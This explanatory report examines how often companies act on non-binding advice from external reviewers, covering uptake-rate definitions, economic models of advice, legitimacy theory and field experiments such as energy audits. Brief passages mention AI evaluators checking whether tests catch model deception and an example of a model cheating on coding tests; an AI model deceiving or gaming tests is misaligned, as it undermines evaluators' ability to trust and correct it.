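# How often companies act on non-binding advice from their own external reviewers

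## What counts as non-binding advice, and as acting on it

Many companies ask outsiders to review their work and suggest changes, while keeping the right to refuse. For example, a social media company might pay for a board that criticises its content rules, or an AI developer might let a research group test a model before release. Published figures for how often companies follow the suggestions range from under a fifth to over nine tenths, and much of that spread comes from people using the same words to count different things.

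An *external reviewer* is a person or body outside a company's staff and management that the company has asked to examine its conduct, products or plans. Platform oversight boards review how a social media company applies its content rules and propose changes to the rules. Ethics councils advise on whether and how a company should build or sell something that people may object to. On scientific and safety panels, specialists judge the evidence about a hazard. Outside AI evaluators test a developer's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their job as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about safety-critical capabilities and safeguards.

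An *embedded assessor* is a newer kind of outside evaluator that has continuing access inside an AI developer, within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks, examining how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

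This report counts only reviewers' *non-binding recommendations*, which are specific requests for change that the company has no duty to carry out. If an evaluator reports that a model cheats on coding tests, that is a finding, and nobody can say whether the developer followed it until someone turns it into a request, such as delaying the release. Because the company must have no duty to comply, the definition also excludes regulators, who can fine or forbid, courts, which can issue orders, and the company's own board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive.

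The same body can issue both binding decisions and non-binding advice. Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and the Board's dealings with Meta are the fullest public record of non-binding advice to a company. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. Meta does not have to follow the Board's recommendations on wider policy, but it must answer them publicly within 60 days. A *duty to respond* like this one obliges a company to answer each recommendation, usually in public and by a deadline, but not to follow it.

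### From advice to effect

A reviewer's recommendation must go through several steps before it improves a product, and it can stall at any of them. The table shows what happens to 20 recommendations made to an invented company.

| Step | What has to have happened | Number | Share of those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | The reviewer has made a specific request | 20 | 100% |
| Answered | The company has replied to it | 20 | 100% |
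| Accepted | The company says it will carry it out, in full or in part | 14 | 70% |
| Implemented | The company has made the change | 6 | 30% |
| Verified | Someone other than the company has seen evidence of the change | 4 | 20% |
| Effective | The change has had the result the reviewer wanted | 1 | 5% |

The company did not accept six of the recommendations. It refused four and said it was already doing the other two. Eight of the 14 it accepted are still in progress.

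Rates can be calculated at each row, or from one row to the next. Public audit offices routinely do this. They examine government bodies, so they are not external reviewers in the sense used here, but those bodies can often decline their advice, and the offices have tracked it for decades. In its 2023 report, the Colorado Office of the State Auditor said that audited bodies had agreed to 98% of its recommendations and, by June 30, 2023, had implemented 94% of the ones they agreed to. A reader who saw only the 94% could easily take it for a share of all the office's recommendations. The office's *Annual Report* (2025) covers 1,200 recommendations made over five years, and found that 6% of the accepted ones had not been fully implemented by June 2025.

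A company's answer to a recommendation may do little more than acknowledge it. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* sets three tests for a comprehensive answer: whether Meta addressed every part of the request, gave a concrete timeline and committed to action.

*Acceptance* is a company's statement of what it intends to do, which may differ from what the reviewer asked. A *reframed recommendation* is one that the company answers by doing something different. In 2021 the Oversight Board asked Meta for a report on how it had enforced all its content rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta replied that it would keep looking for ways to communicate how well it was combating COVID-19 misinformation, a much narrower subject. *Burden of Proof*, an account by Board staff (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues) of how they track Meta's responses, attributes the mismatch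 partly to the Board's own drafting, which combined several requests and set no benchmark for success. The mismatch was corrected in a later conversation.

Anyone counting implemented recommendations must decide how to treat partial compliance. *RIM*, Suntharanurak's proposal for measuring uptake of public audit advice, scores a partly implemented recommendation as not implemented. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2009), which audits federal bodies for Congress, counted a recommendation as implemented if the action met its intent, even if it departed from the exact wording. The Oversight Board keeps a separate category for partial implementation.

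*Verified implementation* means that someone other than the company has seen evidence that the company made the change. EUROSAI's *Follow-up of the implementation of audit recommendations* (2020), a survey of European public audit offices, found that follow-up could rest on the audited body's own report, a brief check by the auditor or a full follow-up audit. An implementation rate based only on audited bodies' own reports shows how many recommendations they say they carried out.

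A company can say it has acted on advice without providing the evidence its reviewer asked for, even when both report publicly on it. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* page defines "complete" as having finished full or partial implementation in line with Meta's own response, which need not match what the Board asked. In one case, the Board asked that researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older Meta tool for studying public posts, get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. It would count this as implemented once Meta supplied a full list of the former users and showed that at least 75% of them had got access on time. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declined on privacy grounds to share any such list, described a new application portal, and marked the item complete.

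Whether a change worked is a separate question. Shiffman and colleagues distinguish implementation data, which show that Meta did what it said, from impact data, such as error rates before and after the change. Outsiders seldom have impact data. Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* acknowledges that the company assesses effectiveness mainly by analyzing its internal data, though the Board runs some analyses of its own with Meta's research tools.

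### Two formulas

An *uptake rate* is the share of recommendations acted on, and it means little until someone states the numerator and the denominator. Two denominators are common:

- Uptake of issued recommendations = implemented ÷ issued
- Uptake of closed recommendations = implemented ÷ closed

A *closed recommendation* is one that the company has finished acting on or has refused, so no further action is expected. The invented company has closed 12: the six it implemented, the four it refused and the two it said it already met. Its uptake rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, by the first formula and 6 ÷ 12, or 50%, by the second.

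In real records, the implementation rate also depends on whether open recommendations are counted. GAO made 3,099 recommendations to the US Department of Defense between fiscal years 2001 and 2008. By September 30, 2009, it listed 1,878 as implemented and 841 as still open. The implemented recommendations were 61% of all those issued and 83% of those closed.

I would not call either formula the correct one, and

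## Why a company would seek advice it can refuse

An outside reviewer costs a company money, takes up staff time, and can embarrass the company when it refuses a recommendation. Economists who model advice mostly assume that the company accepts this because the reviewer knows something it does not. Sociologists offer a less flattering explanation, that having a reviewer makes the company look responsible whether or not it follows the advice. Both explanations can be true of the same company, but they lead to different interpretations of the same uptake rate.

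### What an adviser with other interests can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of advice. An adviser knows a fact that the decision maker does not know and cannot check, and each knows what the other wants. The adviser sends a message, and the decision maker responds with an action that affects them both. Economists call this *cheap talk* because a false message is as easy to send as a true one.

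Suppose a reviewer knows how dangerous a product is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. The company wants its spending on safeguards to match the danger, so it would spend 40 on a danger of 40. The reviewer would like it to spend 5 more. If the company believed exact reports, the reviewer would report 45 when the danger was 40. The company would expect this and discount the figure, the reviewer would inflate it further, and exact reports would become useless.

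The reviewer can still credibly give a rough report by naming one of a few bands that the danger falls in, because exaggerating by a whole band would make the company spend more than even the reviewer wants. Sobel and Crawford proved that communication in their model always takes this form. (Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired errors in the proof; the theorem stands.) The formula in Dean's lecture slides on the model, *Cheap Talk* (2017), gives at most three bands in this example: 0 to about 13, 13 to 47, and 47 to 100. The company spends the midpoint of whichever band it hears. Three bands are possible only if the two sides disagree by less than about 8 points, and two only if they disagree by less than 25. If they disagree by 25 or more, the company learns nothing. Communication can fail even when their aims are closer, because it is always a stable outcome for the reviewer to talk at random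 and the company to ignore it.

A company learns most from a reviewer whose aims are close to its own, which is in tension with the usual demand for independent reviewers. It will struggle to believe a reviewer who wants far more caution than it does, even when the reviewer is right. Evidence the company can check, such as a test its own engineers can rerun, avoids this problem because nobody has to take the reviewer's word for the result.

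The model also makes it harder to explain why a company would keep the right to refuse advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares asking a better-informed adviser with handing over the decision. Handing it over is better for the decision maker if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty, because the adviser then acts on everything it knows instead of communicating only a rough range. Keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

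By this reasoning, a company that wanted a reviewer's knowledge and roughly shared the reviewer's aims would often do better to commit to following the advice. Keeping the veto suggests that the company expects serious disagreement or wants something other than knowledge. Two points weaken this inference. In some models where the company can only accept or reject a recommendation, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome. A reviewer who knows more than the company about a danger may also know much less about the cost of removing it.

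### Who decides in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal (the boss) hires an agent to find a project. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are bad enough that nobody wants to pick blindly. Both put effort into finding out, and either may fail. If the principal finds out, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she approves whatever the agent proposes, because on average it is better than doing nothing. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

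The agents in their model are subordinates, but the same arithmetic applies to outside advisers. Suppose a company works out which project suits it best 40% of the time, and that it and its adviser favour the same project half the time. The company approves the adviser's proposals in the 60% of cases where it has no view of its own and in half of the other 40%, so the uptake rate is 80%. If the company gets busier and works out the answer only 10% of the time, uptake rises to 95%, although the two agree no more often than before.

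In the model, a principal with too many subordinates to supervise or a product that will soon be obsolete investigates less and approves more. A high uptake rate can therefore result from a company not examining the advice closely.

Overruling people also has drawbacks. An agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding things out, and one whose aims differ sharply from the principal's may hold back information that would help her overrule him. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient principal may therefore build a reputation for intervening only in matters important to her and let the agent decide the rest.

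All of this assumes that an uninformed principal gains, on average, from the agent's favourite project. But safety reviewers often ask a company to give up something profitable, such as an early release date. A company with no view of its own has little reason to approve such requests by default, so ignorance would probably make it less likely to follow the advice.

### Advice backed by a threat

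Shareholders in a public company can vote for a proposal that management remains free to reject. Levit and Malenko (2011) modelled such votes in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*. In their model, nonbinding votes generally do not convey shareholders' views to managers when the two sides' interests diverge, whereas binding votes always convey some information.

A reluctant management gives way only if support is overwhelming, so a shareholder's vote matters only when most other shareholders are already in favour. A shareholder with private doubts should then defer to the majority and vote yes. If all shareholders reason this way, they all vote yes and the tally carries no information.

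Levit and Malenko also considered an activist investor who can discipline management, for example by campaigning to replace the directors. Surprisingly, the activist makes the vote more informative only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with those of the other shareholders. In a plain-language summary, *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (2010), they note that non-binding votes sometimes convey more information than binding ones, so shareholders might prefer them if given the choice. These results are about votes by many people, so they apply more naturally to a large panel that votes on its advice than to a single evaluator.

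*Soft Shareholder Activism* (Levit, 2018) models a situation closer to that of a lone adviser. One activist investor knows what a change would be worth to a firm, and the board does not. The board cares about the firm's value but also enjoys the status quo. If the firm is worth 100 now and keeping the status quo is worth 10 to the board, the board will want a change only if it expects the firm to be worth more than 110 afterwards, while shareholders would want any change expected to bring the value above 100.

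The activist sends the board a private message that it cannot verify, which Levit likens to a recommendation or a non-binding demand. If the board ignores it, the activist can sell her shares, do nothing or launch a costly public campaign, which succeeds only if it convinces other shareholders that the change is a good idea. The board follows the advice either because it is persuaded or because it fears a successful campaign, so a credible threat of a campaign makes private advice more effective. The option to sell can also help, because an activist who keeps her shares and campaigns when she could have sold at a good price shows that she believes her own advice.

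Levit warns that counting only public disputes makes private advisers look less influential than they are, because a public campaign is a sign that private advice has failed. In 2012, for example, the hedge fund Elliott Management opened private talks with BMC Software about BMC's future. BMC responded with a press release and a takeover defence, and Elliott then went public. If the talks had worked, outsiders might never have heard of them.

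### A rule for refusals

Fear of exposure is enough to build a simple rule for when a company follows advice:

**Adopt the recommendation if net cost ≤ p × R**

Here *p* is the chance that a refusal becomes known, and *R* is the damage to the company if it does. The net cost is what the change costs the company, minus whatever the company expects to gain from it.

Suppose there are ten possible recommendations, with net costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A refusal would do damage of 10 if it became public, and the chance of that is 30%, so the expected damage, pR, is 3. The company adopts the three recommendations with net costs of 3 or less and refuses the other seven. Its uptake rate, as a share of recommendations issued, is 30%.

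Now suppose the adviser tires of being refused and drops every recommendation that costs more than 4. Four recommendations remain, and the company adopts the same three as before. The adoption rate rises to 75%, even though the company's actions haven't changed.

Publicity has a different effect. If the chance of exposure doubles to 60%, pR rises to 6, and the company adopts six of the original ten.

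| Recommendations issued | pR | Adopted | Uptake of issued | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3 | 3 | 30% | 27 |
| Only those costing 4 or less | 3 | 3 | 75% | 9 |
| All ten | 6 | 6 | 60% | 45 |
| Only those costing 4 or less | 6 | 4 | 100% | 10 |

The adviser with the perfect acceptance record in the last row gets four changes made, while the one with a 60% record gets six. Aghion and Tirole noted that anyone who measures an agent's authority by how often the principal overrules him must correct for proposals the agent withheld because he knew they would be rejected. Outsiders can rarely make that correction, since advisers do not usually publish the recommendations they decided not to make.

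The last column adds the net cost of each adopted recommendation to the expected damage from each refusal. If the adviser makes all ten recommendations and pR is 3, the company bears a cost of 1 + 2 + 3 for the changes and 7 × 3 for the refusals, a total of 27. A company would appoint such an adviser only if it gained at least that much in some other way. When the adviser censors itself, the cost falls to 9 and the uptake rate more than doubles, so both sides have a reason to prefer the shorter list.

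The rule changes if a company can accept a recommendation and then not implement it. Suppose a refusal has a 60% chance of becoming known, because the company must answer in public, but a broken promise has only a 20% chance, because nobody checks. If either would do damage of 10 once known, the expected damage is 6 for refusing and 2 for quietly dropping a promise. The company will then accept all ten recommendations and implement two. A duty to respond is therefore much more effective when someone also verifies implementation.

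How much a refusal damages a company surely depends on the request, since ignoring a warning about a lethal defect would look far worse than declining to publish another report. A company may therefore adopt some very expensive recommendations and refuse others that would cost little.

### Advisers as a source of legitimacy

Under the rule, some other benefit has to justify having an adviser. Meyer and Rowan (1977) describe a possible benefit in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that many organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society regards them as the mark of a properly run organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money and better odds of survival, whether or not the new structure improves the work. Meyer and Rowan call the shared beliefs behind these structures myths because people take the structures' usefulness for granted.

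Some of their examples resemble advisory bodies. Economic analyses can help justify a firm's plans to investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them", and if the plans fail, managers can cite the analyses as proof of their prudence. Prestigious consultants can bring "external blessings" that are hard to justify by any gain in productivity. An advisory council could likewise reassure the public before a launch and help the company defend itself after an accident.

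A structure adopted for appearance may get in the way of the work, so organisations use *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure separate from daily work. Goals stay vague, managers neglect to carry programmes through, and inspection becomes a ceremony. A decoupled council would meet and publish while product teams carried on as before. Such organisations also try to minimise inspection, because close inspection would expose the gap. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and other outsiders tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value.

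Meyer and Rowan expect organizations to adopt practices in order to look legitimate mostly where results are hard to judge. Organizations whose output customers can inspect survive by being efficient. Schools and research units, whose output is hard to appraise, depend more on looking legitimate. The safety of a new technology seems similarly hard to judge, as years may pass before anyone can tell whether a precaution was worth taking.

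Meyer and Rowan argue from examples, and they propose tests of their claims without running any. They say that the confidence and good faith on display in decoupled organisations is in no way fraudulent, and they take no position on whether such organisations serve society well or badly overall. People inside a company may sincerely believe in the council even though nobody leaves time in the schedule to act on its advice.

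### Telling the two explanations apart

The benign explanation is that a company seeks advice to learn what it does not know, and keeps the right to refuse because the reviewer's knowledge is also limited. The reviewer does not pay for the changes, may not know the engineering or legal constraints, and is sometimes wrong. If this explanation is right, refusals are a sign that the company weighs the advice it receives. An especially curious company might invite far more suggestions than it could use, and therefore act on only a small share of them.

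In terms of the rule, useful advice works by changing the company's estimate of the net cost. Suppose the company expects a repair to cost 5, and the reviewer shows that leaving the defect alone would cost it 8. The net cost of the repair is then −3, so the company will make it even if nobody would ever hear of a refusal.

The sceptical explanation is that the company wants the appearance of scrutiny. It would then benefit from appointing reviewers, and would want their advice to require as little change as possible. Such a company would favour famous reviewers and broad terms of reference, and it would resist publication and follow-up checks because both make it easier for outsiders to notice when it refuses advice. Its uptake rate might still be high if the reviewers had learned to avoid recommendations it would refuse.

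An uptake rate alone therefore cannot distinguish between the two motives. It would help to know how much advice the company follows when pR is zero, that is, when no refusal could ever become known. Suppose a reviewer writes twenty recommendations of similar cost and quality, and a coin toss decides which ones the company must answer in public and which stay confidential for good. A year later, an independent auditor checks which ones the company has implemented. The company wanted the knowledge if it has implemented about as many of the confidential recommendations as of the public ones, but it wanted to be seen listening if it has implemented most of the public ones and hardly any of the others.

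The reviewer must finish writing before the coin toss, or it will tailor its requests to the audience. The auditor must check implementation, since a company can easily accept advice without acting on it. The confidentiality must be permanent, because the board in Levit's model follows private advice partly out of fear that the activist will go public later.

A company that cared only about appearances would have little reason to volunteer for such a test. The next best evidence is a single costly change that a company made after confidential advice and that outsiders could not have seen. If a company drops a profitable feature because a reviewer privately showed it a flaw, fear of exposure is a poor explanation. Inexpensive changes are much weaker evidence, because even a company that cares only about appearances will accept a free improvement.

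## Experiments on how people and firms treat advice

A company that follows a recommendation might have made the same change anyway. Experiments address this by randomly assigning people or firms to receive different advice, or different help with it, so that a later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Psychologists have run many such experiments on individuals, but experiments on firms are much rarer. Of two in India, one tested the effect of having consultants help firms carry out their advice, and the other tested the effect of ending auditors' dependence on the firms they audit.

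### How far people move towards advice

In the usual laboratory task, the *judge-advisor system*, a participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate and may then revise. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

**Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)**

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 200 coins, the adviser says 300, and the participant settles on 240. The weight of advice is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1.

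When two people are equally well informed and make independent mistakes, averaging their estimates cancels some of the error. Psychologists therefore often use a weight of 0.5 as the benchmark, meaning that a person moves halfway from their own estimate to the adviser's. Most people move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the adviser's.

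The true average is probably somewhat lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Researchers also usually record a zero when a participant moves away from the advice, which pushes the average up.

Weight of advice measures how far people move toward a recommendation, so a weight of 0.39 does not mean that they follow 39% of recommendations. If a company plans to test a product for 10 weeks, a reviewer recommends 20, and the company settles on 14, its weight of advice is 0.4. In an uptake rate, that decision would count as partial implementation or as a refusal.

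The same average weight can also come from very different behaviour. It is 0.4 if 40 out of 100 people adopt the advice outright and 60 ignore it, but also if all 100 move 40% of the way toward it. Soll and Larrick pointed out this problem, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. A newer meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, therefore treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate choices. Across more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, compromise was the most common choice and outright adoption was fairly rare. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

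Many recommendations to companies leave little room for compromise. For example, a company either publishes a document or does not. Bailey and colleagues did not cover choices between different kinds of options, so their average is a poor guide to how companies treat these recommendations.

### What makes people give advice more weight

An adviser's apparent expertise has the clearest effect on how much weight people give the advice. Researchers have presented advisers as experts, as novices, or in neutral terms such as "another participant". Bailey and colleagues found that people gave noticeably more weight to advisers who sounded good, but gave an unknown adviser only slightly more weight than one who sounded poor. They found no separate effect of the advice's actual accuracy, although only about a third of the results included that information.

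People do notice how accurate an adviser is if they get regular feedback. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment in which Yaniv and Kleinberger paired people at random with a good or a poor adviser on general-knowledge questions. Nobody told the participants which kind they had, but they could work it out from the answers, and they ended up giving good advisers twice as much weight as poor ones. A company taking safety advice rarely gets feedback this clear, since it may never learn whether a precaution prevented an accident.

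Bailey and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also took more advice on hard decisions. In their own data, participants who knew little about the adviser gave advice more weight on uncertain or subjective matters, such as stock forecasts, than on matters with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities. This comparison is mostly between studies that may have differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence about cause than a random pairing.

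| Situation | Average weight of advice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All results pooled | 0.39 | Bailey and colleagues |
| Adviser described in ways that suggest poor advice | 0.32 | Same |
| Adviser described neutrally | 0.37 | Same |
| Adviser described in ways that suggest good advice | 0.48 | Same |
| Neutral adviser, question with one correct answer | 0.35 | Same |
| Neutral adviser, uncertain or subjective question | 0.55 | Same |
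| Adviser who proved inaccurate | 0.26 | Yaniv and Kleinberger |
| Adviser who proved accurate | 0.52 | Yaniv and Kleinberger |

The evidence on payment is less secure. *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) reported three experiments in which people relied more on advice they had paid for than on free advice of the same quality. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, participants gave still more weight to advice when its price rose, and Gino's explanation was that people want to justify money they have already spent. I would not rely much on this finding until other researchers have repeated it. Many Co-Authors, a project that reviews the data behind Gino's work, has a page on the paper (*Living #136*), which carries no statement from Gino.

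In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) let 1,503 participants submit either their own score on a task or that of a higher-scoring adviser. About a quarter of the time, participants chose their own score and lost money by doing so. They were less likely to use an adviser who was relatively highly paid, and they ignored good advice more often when the adviser had done better through skill than through luck. Ronayne and Sgroi attribute the results partly to envy.

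*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment a little closer to decisions at work, in which 69 participants each made 32 forecasts with advice from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. By the usual measure, they gave the personal AI a weight of 0.41 and the human expert 0.44, much like participants in older studies. When both AIs gave advice, participants left about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. A statistical model fitted to the same forecasts gave the human expert a weight of 0.55, so that result depends on the method.

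Laboratory experiments can show that a feature of the adviser changes how individuals respond, but they are much less informative about companies, which usually decide in groups. Bailey and colleagues excluded group decisions. The limited evidence on pairs suggests that they give advice less weight than individuals do because they are more confident in their own answers. In 111 of the 129 samples, participants dealt with the adviser through a computer. Participants guessing the number of coins in a jar also had no reason to prefer a particular answer, whereas a company may strongly want its product to be safe enough to sell.

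### Free consulting for Indian textile firms

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, studied firms that wove cotton fabric near Mumbai. Their consultants, from a large international firm, telephoned 66 companies and offered free help with management. Seventeen, or 26%, agreed to take part. The others mostly replied that they did not need help or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week. Bloom and colleagues suspected that some also did not want outsiders to see tax or regulatory irregularities.

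The consultants had a list of 38 practices, such as recording why machines broke down, labelling yarn by type and colour, and reviewing quality defects every day. They spent a month at each of 20 plants and gave each one a detailed analysis of its management. Six randomly chosen control plants then received little more than regular measurement. At the other 14, the consultants stayed for four more months to help managers adopt the practices. If a plant agreed to hold daily production meetings, for example, a consultant attended and helped run them for the first few weeks. On average, the supported plants received 733 hours of consulting and the control plants received 225.

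The supported plants raised their use of the 38 practices from 25.6% to 63.4%, a gain of 37.8 percentage points. The control plants gained about 12 points and typically left out the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings.

The 63.4% includes practices that the plants already followed, so it is not an uptake rate. The average supported plant started with about 10 of the 38 practices and ended with about 24. It adopted about 14 of the 28 it lacked, an uptake rate of roughly 50%. The control plants added between four and five practices. If they started from a similar level, their uptake rate was about one in six.

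Because the researchers chose the control plants at random, the gap between the two groups is good evidence that practical help caused more adoption. But the sample was small, at 20 plants in 17 firms. The experiment also cannot show how much the written diagnosis achieved by itself, because every plant in the comparison received one and the control plants might have improved a little without it.

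The consultants measured how much of their own advice the firms adopted, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Bloom and colleagues tried to guard against this by sending a member of the research team to the firms about every two months to go through the data with the directors and look at the factory floors.

Even with free help on site, the average plant left half of the practices it lacked unadopted. Bloom and colleagues estimated in the 2011 paper that the changes raised productivity by 11% and annual profit by about $230,000. In the summary of the published version, they put the productivity gain at 17% in the first year. The net cost was negative, so by the rule for refusals in the previous section, the firms should have adopted the practices. But many owners had not heard of them or did not believe they would help. Directors often began with a trial of the easiest changes in one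 part of the factory and moved on to harder ones once they saw results. Studies of energy-saving advice have much larger samples but no random assignment.

Nine years after the experiment, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back and found that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). Firms often blamed this on managers leaving and directors having too little time. The gap between supported and control plants was still large and statistically significant. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

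If the average plant dropped half of its 14 new practices, it still had about seven of the 28 it originally lacked. Its uptake rate would then be 50% when the consultants left and about 25% nine years later. A recommendation that a company truly implemented can therefore lapse without anyone deciding to reject it, and tracking that ends when an item is closed will miss this.

### Changing who pays the auditor

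In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the factory and the state regulator a report that includes recommendations on pollution control. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to report what the factory wants. External reviewers face a similar conflict between being candid and keeping a client, but these auditors do not count as external reviewers in this report because the law requires their audits.

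Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories. About half carried on as before. The reform changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories in the control group reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
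- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements received more money.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at a sample of control factories, which showed that the ordinary audits were unreliable. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but in the repeat measurements 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the ordinary audits falsely showed compliance.

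The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so the change cannot be due entirely to more honest firms joining the scheme. The researchers tested the four reforms together, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

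About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the control group, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. A few very dirty control factories account for part of that difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they thought the extreme readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The rise was small because the reductions came mainly from factories far above the limits.

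Factories probably responded at all because the regulator could punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the sample, and it reserved its harshest penalties for those far over the pollution limits. Honest audits made violations more likely to become known, but without the threat of penalties they might have changed little. The researchers measured pollution but did not track the auditors' recommendations, so the experiment does not show how often factories followed them.

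### Advice that would cost a large company money

Neither Indian experiment tested costly advice that a firm was free to ignore. The textile firms could refuse, but they stood to gain from accepting. Cleaning up cost the Gujarat factories money, but they faced legal penalties if they refused. A large company whose reviewer asks it to withdraw a profitable product can't expect higher profit from complying, and usually no regulator is waiting to act on the reviewer's report.

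Size may also matter, though it is hard to say in which direction. The textile firms averaged about 270 employees, and the owner's relatives held every board seat, so a single busy director could hold up a change. A large company can assign staff to carry out recommendations, but it may need agreement from several departments, some of which would lose revenue.

The textile experiment suggests that low uptake is weak evidence of bad faith. Firms that had volunteered for free and profitable advice still did not act on much of it, often because they doubted it or lacked time. The Gujarat results are a reason for caution about high uptake, since a reviewer who depends on the company for income may report that all is well and recommend few changes.

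A large company could run a version of the textile experiment on itself. It could send the same recommendations to dozens of product teams, give half the teams extra staff to carry them out, and have an outsider check all the teams a year later. This would not work for a decision the company makes only once, such as whether to delay a launch.

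## Large samples of advice that firms could refuse

The textile experiment in India covered 17 firms, too few to show which kinds of advice firms tend to follow. Three much larger American records cover free energy audits of factories, shareholder proposals that won a majority vote, and an advertising industry body's requests that companies drop misleading claims. None of these advisers is an ethics board, and nobody assigned their advice at random.

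### Free energy audits

Since 1976, the US government has paid universities to send engineering students and staff into small and medium-sized factories to look for ways to save energy. The programme, long called the Industrial Assessment Centers, is now the Industrial Training and Assessment Centers (ITAC). After a visit, the team reports the estimated cost and yearly savings of each recommendation. Six to nine months later, it phones to ask what the plant has done. By August 31, 2026, the teams had made 170,025 recommendations in 23,126 assessments, according to ITAC's *Saving Energy and Reducing Costs for Small and Medium-sized US Manufacturers*.

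These teams nearly fit this report's definition of external reviewers, since the plant agrees to the visit and can ignore the advice. They differ from an ethics or safety board mainly in that nearly all their recommendations are supposed to save the company money. A plant also loses almost nothing by refusing, because it has paid no fee and the public database does not identify it. In the rule for refusals, pR is close to zero, so a plant should adopt only the changes it expects to gain from.

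Plants adopt about half of the recommendations they receive. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, found that 9,034 plants had adopted 53% of the 38,920 energy recommendations made to them between 1981 and 2000. Muthulingam, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Efficiency in Small and Medium-Sized Manufacturing Firms*, found that plants had adopted 50.16% of 89,299 recommendations made between 1981 and 2006. In the current database, ITAC's *Average Implementation Rate for All Matching Recommendations* lists 70,564 of the 138,905 energy recommendations with a known outcome as implemented, or 50.8%. Including the other 14,280, which have no known outcome, in the denominator lowers the rate to 46.1%.

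The programme counts a recommendation as implemented if staff at the plant say by telephone that they will definitely carry it out within 12 months. It also counts some plants as adopters when they installed only half of the recommended lighting. The figures therefore include advice that was accepted but not yet carried out, and they rely on self-reporting.

Counting recommendations also gives a small repair the same weight as a new generator. In Anderson and Newell's sample, the adopted projects had an estimated total cost of about $103 million, and the rejected ones $186 million. Plants adopted 53% of the recommendations by number, 46% by yearly savings, and only about 36% by cost.

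### Cost, payback and hidden costs

The *payback period* is the time a project takes to repay its cost. A $6,000 repair that saves $4,000 a year has a payback period of 18 months. Firms adopted about 65% of projects that would pay for themselves within days and about 40% of those that would take nine years.

Plants responded more to the initial cost than to the savings. Anderson and Newell estimated that a 10% higher cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while 10% higher savings raised it by about 0.6. They compared recommendations made to the same plant, so the result can't be due to some plants being keener on saving energy than others. But expensive projects may also be more disruptive, and the records don't measure disruption. Changes to operations, for example, were cheap and paid back quickly, yet plants adopted only half of them, perhaps because some required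 a temporary shutdown.

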